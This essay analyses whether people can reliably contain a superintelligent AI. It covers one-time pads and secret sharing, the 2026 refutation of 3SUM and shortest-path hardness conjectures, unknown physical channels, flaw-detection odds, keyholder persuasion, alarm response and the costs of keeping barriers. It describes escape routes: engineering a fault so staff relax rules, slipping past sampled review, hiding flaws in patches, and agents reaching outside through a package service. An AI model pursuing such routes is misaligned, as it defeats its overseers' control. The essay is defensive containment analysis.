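In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that people can build reliable safeguards against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. They argue that a superintelligence would still face limits from computational complexity, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world, and that security engineers could build on these limits. They do not claim that a perfect defence is possible.

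Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine Alice sending Bob a message while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. They start with an AIvan that can find stored keys, then make it more capable until it can invent new physics. The defenders respond by moving their keys offline, shielding their equipment from radio signals, adopting ciphers meant to resist quantum computers, and finally using a one-time pad.

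A one-time pad is a random key, as long as the message, that Alice and Bob share in advance and use only once. Alice flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose AIvan intercepts 101. If the message was 000, the key must have been 101. If it was 001, the key must have been 100, and so on for all eight possible messages. Every key was equally likely, so the intercepted text gives AIvan no reason to prefer one message to another. More intelligence doesn't help, because the text alone doesn't contain the information AIvan wants.

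The same reasoning applies to a lock that accepts three attempts and then shuts for good. If the agent knows nothing about the lock's random 40-bit code, its chance of guessing it is about three in a trillion. These information-theoretic limits, like those on how much a channel of known capacity can carry, follow from counting possibilities and don't depend on how hard any calculation is.

Keys depend on real randomness. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that some uncertainty at the atomic scale is irreducible, so even an arbitrarily intelligent agent could not predict certain events. A key generated from such events is safe from prediction, though a faulty generator could still produce guessable keys.

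An obvious objection to the RAND hypothesis is that people have already defeated many of the safeguards it recommends. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached machinery in an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection. It could cross the gap on removable drives, so it is evidence against the premise that every effect passes through the barrier. It is not evidence against the premise about limits, because it did not break a law of physics.

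The Alice and Bob example has a different weakness as a model of containment. AIvan is outside the conversation, whereas the coding agent writes some of the messages itself. A one-time pad could hide the company's backups from the agent, but it would not stop the agent from putting a key it had read into a patch.

### Conjectured limits and the hardness results of 2026

Most deployed ciphers use a short key for a long message, so they cannot have the one-time pad's guarantee. An agent with unlimited computing power could try every key until one produced readable text, but physics rules out this particular method. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists several physical limits on computers, including the Landauer principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. At room temperature, erasing one bit for each possible 256-bit key would use more energy than the Sun emits in 10²² years.

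However, an agent might not have to try every key. Practical cryptography relies on the unproven assumption that no much faster method exists. *Governable AI* (2025) correctly states that cryptographic guarantees hold at any level of intelligence if the underlying assumptions remain valid and the keys don't leak. But it then treats the assumption as proven when it concludes that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cipher only by exhaustive search.

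In October 2026, two well-known conjectures about how fast certain problems can be solved turned out to be false. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and after decades without much improvement, researchers hypothesized that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. A similar hypothesis held that the exponent could not go below 3 for finding the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm and later verified the main results in Lean, a system for checking proofs.

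These savings are tiny, and the result breaks no deployed system. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method saves less than 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers. It would halve the steps only on a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

But the evidence for both hypotheses had seemed good. Each problem reduces to a question about triangles in networks, which many researchers had come to regard as one of the most reliably hard in the field. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with different algebraic identities, without success. The techniques that Claude adapted date from 1981 and 1982, so the solution needed no recent mathematics. By 17 November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, had found a different 3SUM method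 that takes about five pages to explain, and had refuted a related family of hypotheses.

Researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard, by showing that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for 3SUM or shortest paths. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, points out that these proofs are still correct but no longer provide evidence of hardness. Similarly, if a barrier's security proof assumes a conjecture that later fails, the barrier might not be secure even though the proof is still valid. Fischer recovers many of the lost results by assuming another conjecture, which may be a good one but could also fail.

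The new algorithm did not refute every hardness conjecture. For example, it does not speed up the general problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Long failure to solve a problem is evidence that it is hard, but the strength of that evidence depends on the abilities of those who have tried. It is therefore weakest as evidence that the problem is hard for an agent more capable than all of them.

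Even a proven hardness result may offer little protection. *10 quick takes about AGI* observes that such results mostly concern exact methods that work for every case of a problem, while an agent needs to solve only the case it faces. Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that complexity theory does not imply that AI will be weak, because agents can also gain from better constant factors, more resources and small advantages in intelligence. Cryptographers answer part of this objection by choosing problems that seem hard in almost every random case, but this hardness is also a conjecture, and a stronger one than the conjecture that a problem is hard in its worst cases.

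The first premise is therefore very strong for limits that come from counting and weaker for limits that come from unsuccessful searches. Operators can use this difference by keeping the company's key on a machine that the coding agent cannot reach, so the agent has nothing to decrypt. If they gave the agent an encrypted copy instead, the key's security would depend on a conjecture.

### Effects that nobody thought of

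A barrier limits only the channels that pass through it. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) considers agents whose possible strategies people cannot hold in their minds. A chess novice cannot foresee everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but can be confident that it won't knock the board over. An agent can therefore be unpredictable in one domain and predictable in a wider one.

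*Strong uncontainability* describes a harder case. Someone from the tenth century guessing how people in the twentieth century would cool their houses might suggest diverting a stream through the living room, but would not think of an air conditioner. Even if they saw an exact blueprint of one, they would not expect it to work, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature. A superintelligence might similarly use a physical effect that its builders would not recognise as a channel.

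One reason to expect this is that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth, although the people of both were equally human. It would be surprising if our generation were the first to know all the relevant laws. But people understand some domains very well. Chemists, for example, know enough to say that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. For computers, *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether the highest probability one could reasonably assign to having contained an AI in a sandbox without rich outputs is closer to 20% or 80%.

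Builders can improve their odds by giving the agent a simpler environment. A dedicated machine in a shielded room with one cable is much closer to tic-tac-toe than a virtual machine in a cloud data centre is. An unknown channel is also harmless unless something outside responds to it. Intelligence cannot fully replace information. *From AGI to ASI* lists incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements among the limits on any agent's ability to predict and control its surroundings. An agent that cannot observe the outside world has few ways to test a theory about the barrier, and a failed test may set off an alarm.

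Nobody can prove the premise that every effect passes through the barrier, because a proof would need a complete list of possible effects. The premise is still plausible for a small, isolated machine. It is much less plausible for a cloud network, where the danger comes mainly from known components rather than unknown physics. OpenAI's agents, for example, used a package service that the company's engineers had installed.

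### A barrier that matches its design

Operators can check automatically that an agent has not replaced the barrier's software. *Governable AI* describes a computer with a small security chip. At startup, the chip checks the program that loads the operating system, then the operating system, then the application. If someone has altered the egress filter's program, the check fails.

Such checks do not show that someone entered the right settings. The software in Irregular's test environments could have passed them all with the network connection open. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) raises a more general difficulty. Provable defences need a precise security assumption, such as a trusted base that the attacker cannot tamper with, and it is unclear what that could be for AI agents. This is a serious problem for defences inside an agent, where instructions and data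 arrive in the same text. It is less serious for a separate barrier, because its builders can at least name the machine, program and list that the agent must not be able to change.

The agent's ability affects the risk from flaws that remain. Suppose testers have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each flaw in a barrier, and the agent can escape if it finds any flaw that survives. The table gives the chance of escape for three agents, assuming that every discovery is independent.

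| Agent's chance of finding a given surviving flaw | Barrier that began with 20 flaws | Barrier that began with 1 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 1% |
| 90% | 85% | 9% |
| 99% | 88% | 10% |

The agent's ability matters a lot at first, but an improvement from 90% to 99% hardly changes the result. Starting with fewer flaws helps against all three agents. This supports Anderson's demand for a small barrier and suggests the premise can be strong for a simple filter with an independent check on its settings. For a large package service, the premise is weak even against agents of ordinary skill.

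The numbers are valid only if the testers had a good chance of finding every flaw. If the testers could not have found some flaws, the testing gives no protection against an agent that can find those.

### Whether only a superintelligence could restrain another

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers "superhuman strategies" the central difficulty in restricting what advanced AI systems can do. These are strategies that people could not have devised or cannot recognise as harmful while they are under way. He compares the available defences to a prison's guards and bars. The guards' task is easier in one respect, because they only need to recognise an escape attempt when it happens, while whoever designs the bars has to block every route in advance.

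In his earlier notes, *Option control*, Carlsmith discussed the hypothesis that only a superintelligent agent could stop another from gaining overwhelming power. He called it "worryingly plausible" but not obviously true. If it is true, defenders would need a superintelligent guard, which might cooperate with the agent it is guarding.

In his later essay, Carlsmith says that stopping superhuman strategies would probably take superhuman work. People might do that work without another superintelligent agent, by combining many weaker or more specialised AI systems that they have good reason to trust. He thinks relying on systems that might be scheming would be extremely risky, because they could have superhuman strategies for colluding.

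Formal verification partly avoids this problem. In Moon and Varshney's method, Dafny checks every proof, so defenders could use even an untrusted superintelligence to prove that a filter's code meets its specification. But a scheming system could still lead them to overlook something the specification should cover.

Carlsmith also recommends attacking the barrier to test it. If an escape would take five steps, a team can attempt each step separately without letting the whole sequence succeed. Like Anderson's panel, he treats a failed attack as limited evidence that the barrier is secure. Even an equally capable team, he adds, might miss a route that the contained agent would find. He concludes that restricting options is most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent, and that anyone building a full superintelligence will probably also need a mature science of controlling its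 motives.

Two Princeton computer scientists reject the comparison that makes the problem look so difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that the property to worry about is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think people can prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, largely with methods that engineers already use. Formal verification is one, and they describe several others:

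- Least privilege gives a system access only to what its task requires. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* also puts this first among its principles for managing the risks of agents.
- A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when something malfunctions.
- A circuit breaker stops a system when a measurement crosses a preset threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that keeping a superintelligence in a box would be a terrifying prospect, but they are optimistic because they do not expect AI to be meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance. Their case therefore supports fixed rules for many ordinary agents, but it does not show that those rules would contain an agent far more capable than its AI-assisted opponents. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also disputes their view that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

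By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were describing AI as transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their paper *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) also describes a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. That gap gives little reassurance about containment, because defeating a barrier is often a task with an easily checked answer. The agent can see whether a connection opened. Building a secure organisation is closer to an open-ended task.

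### What the permitted output can do

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even a perfect barrier would not solve the problem. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI buried under a dozen metres of concrete as "safe, but useless". In their view, people want a superintelligence to produce inventions that no human could, and asking it for a new technology gives it enormous influence.

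Suppose the AI may talk only to Alice. To build its inventions, she has to carry out many steps that she does not fully understand, so the AI acts on the world through her. It does not need to persuade her to break any rule, because following its instructions is her job. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people often mistake their argument for one about manipulating gatekeepers, when they are claiming that developers lose the safety of the box as soon as they use the AI's output.

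The argument is convincing for large programs and machine designs, because users cannot verify that these do only what they should. It is less convincing when a simple program can check the output. A refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis had eluded human experts for decades, yet nobody needs to trust Claude to accept it, because Lean can verify each step of the proof. An AI that could release only machine-checked theorems would still be useful.

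It would also be less useful than a free one. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who worked to understand and simplify the algorithm, needed more than a verdict of "proved". A correct theorem can also be harmful if it describes a weakness in a cipher that people rely on.

The strength of this premise therefore depends on the harm. It is strong if the harm is losing a terabyte of weights and the agent can send out only a few megabytes, or if the harm is leaking a secret that the agent has never been able to read. It is weak if the harm would come from a patch that somebody will run on important machines, because a more capable agent can hide a flaw in the patch more skilfully.

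### People who control the barrier

Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as possible "side channels", ways to get around a security protocol without breaking it. They argue that persuasion is an unreliable attack because it may fail and each attempt risks discovery. Defenders can also require several people to act together.

Secret sharing is one way to enforce this. Suppose a number opens the barrier. The operators choose a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and give each keyholder a different point on the line. Any two keyholders can draw the line and read off the number. One point is not enough, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Exact versions use arithmetic with remainders so that every possible number remains equally likely to someone with only one point. To require three keyholders, the operators use a parabola instead of a line.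 An agent that has persuaded too few keyholders can only guess the number, however intelligent it is, because the points it has contain no information about it.

Suppose the agent must persuade three keyholders and has a 20% chance with each one. If their decisions are independent, it succeeds 0.8% of the time. If it approaches all three and half of those who refuse report the attempt, the operators receive at least one report 78% of the time.

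But the agent may not have to ask to be released. It could cause an inconvenient fault and let the staff decide to relax a rule themselves. Nobody would then feel manipulated or report anything. The keyholders would all be responding to the same fault, so their decisions would not be independent.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that in existing tests of persuasion, subjects often have nothing to lose, or are asked to give up a £20 bonus to charity. This criticism is fair, and the AI-box role-plays don't measure persuasion any better. However, relaxing a barrier often seems to be in an employee's interest because it lets work continue.

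The record on acting on alarms is worse. OpenAI's staff correctly traced an alert to an evaluation but let the evaluation continue for a week after the alert. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that governments and others lack a common framework for responding when people lose control of an AI system, and that there is no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to such a loss. Carlsmith writes that human overseers are also too few to review everything and too slow to respond.

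A fixed-rule filter can check every connection immediately. If reviewers instead sample one action in 100, an agent that needs only three actions has a 97% chance of avoiding review. But people still control the rules, so the premise about people is one of the weakest of the six. Operators can strengthen it considerably by having the barrier stop the agent automatically and requiring several people to restart it.

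### The cost of keeping the barrier

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss whether developers can keep an AI in a box and answer, "They won't." They note that companies already connect AI systems to the internet and to people's email because this makes the systems more profitable. A company that kept its AI tightly confined would lose ground to a more reckless competitor.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces mostly to encourage control, since a poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They cite Waymo, a self-driving car company with a reportedly strong safety culture, which outlasted rivals with worse safety practices, including Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. They also acknowledge that companies in many industries have raced to cut safety costs, which they attribute to those companies not having to pay for the harm they caused.

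Who pays for the damage can determine whether a company keeps a barrier. Suppose a barrier costs a company $10 million a year in delayed work and reduces the annual chance of a $5 billion disaster by one percentage point. It prevents an average of $50 million of harm a year, so it is worth keeping. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, the barrier saves it $5 million a year, and its managers have a financial reason to remove it. Regulation or liability can restore the incentive by making the company pay for more of the harm.

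A barrier does not always reduce an agent's usefulness. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, let the agent work with far fewer permission prompts. A coding agent can do a lot with a well-stocked package mirror, but a research agent without the web may be almost worthless. The premise is reasonably strong for narrow jobs and weak for general assistants. It probably weakens as agents become more capable, because each restriction then prevents more valuable work. Intelligence can weaken a barrier in this way even if the agent never tries to escape.

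### Holding an agent for ever, for a time, or until somebody notices

How strong the premises must be depends on what operators want from the barrier.

| Aim | What it requires | Example with the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the agent for ever | The risk of failure must be zero, or fall fast enough over time | The agent never reaches the internet |
| Hold it for a stated time | The total risk must stay small over that period | The key stays secret until its replacement tomorrow |
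| Raise the chance of noticing | An alarm must be likelier than an escape, and people must respond | The agent uses a decoy credential before it finds a real one |

A barrier with a constant 1% chance of failing each year has a 90% chance of lasting ten years, a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. No premise about people or budgets is reliable enough for a thousand years, so the argument fails as a case for permanent containment, however intelligent the agent is.

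A stated time is more realistic if the risk stays stable, but it may not. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect defenders to use the time they gain to observe and adapt. But if organisations take years to improve their safeguards while AI capabilities grow in months, defenders could fall further behind. A time limit therefore makes most sense when it ends with a specific action, such as replacing a key or retiring a model.

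To raise the chance of noticing an escape attempt before one succeeds, operators need a barrier that is good relative to the agent. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of triggering an alarm that ends the run, and the agent keeps trying until one of these happens. The alarm comes first 95% of the time. If a more capable agent succeeds on 5% of attempts and triggers the alarm on 5%, the alarm comes first only 50% of the time.

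Carlsmith argues that an imperfect barrier can also influence the agent's choices, because making escape harder makes an attempt less attractive compared with cooperating. But this benefit depends on what the agent wants and how it weighs the risk of failure, so operators cannot include it in a guarantee meant to hold for any agent.
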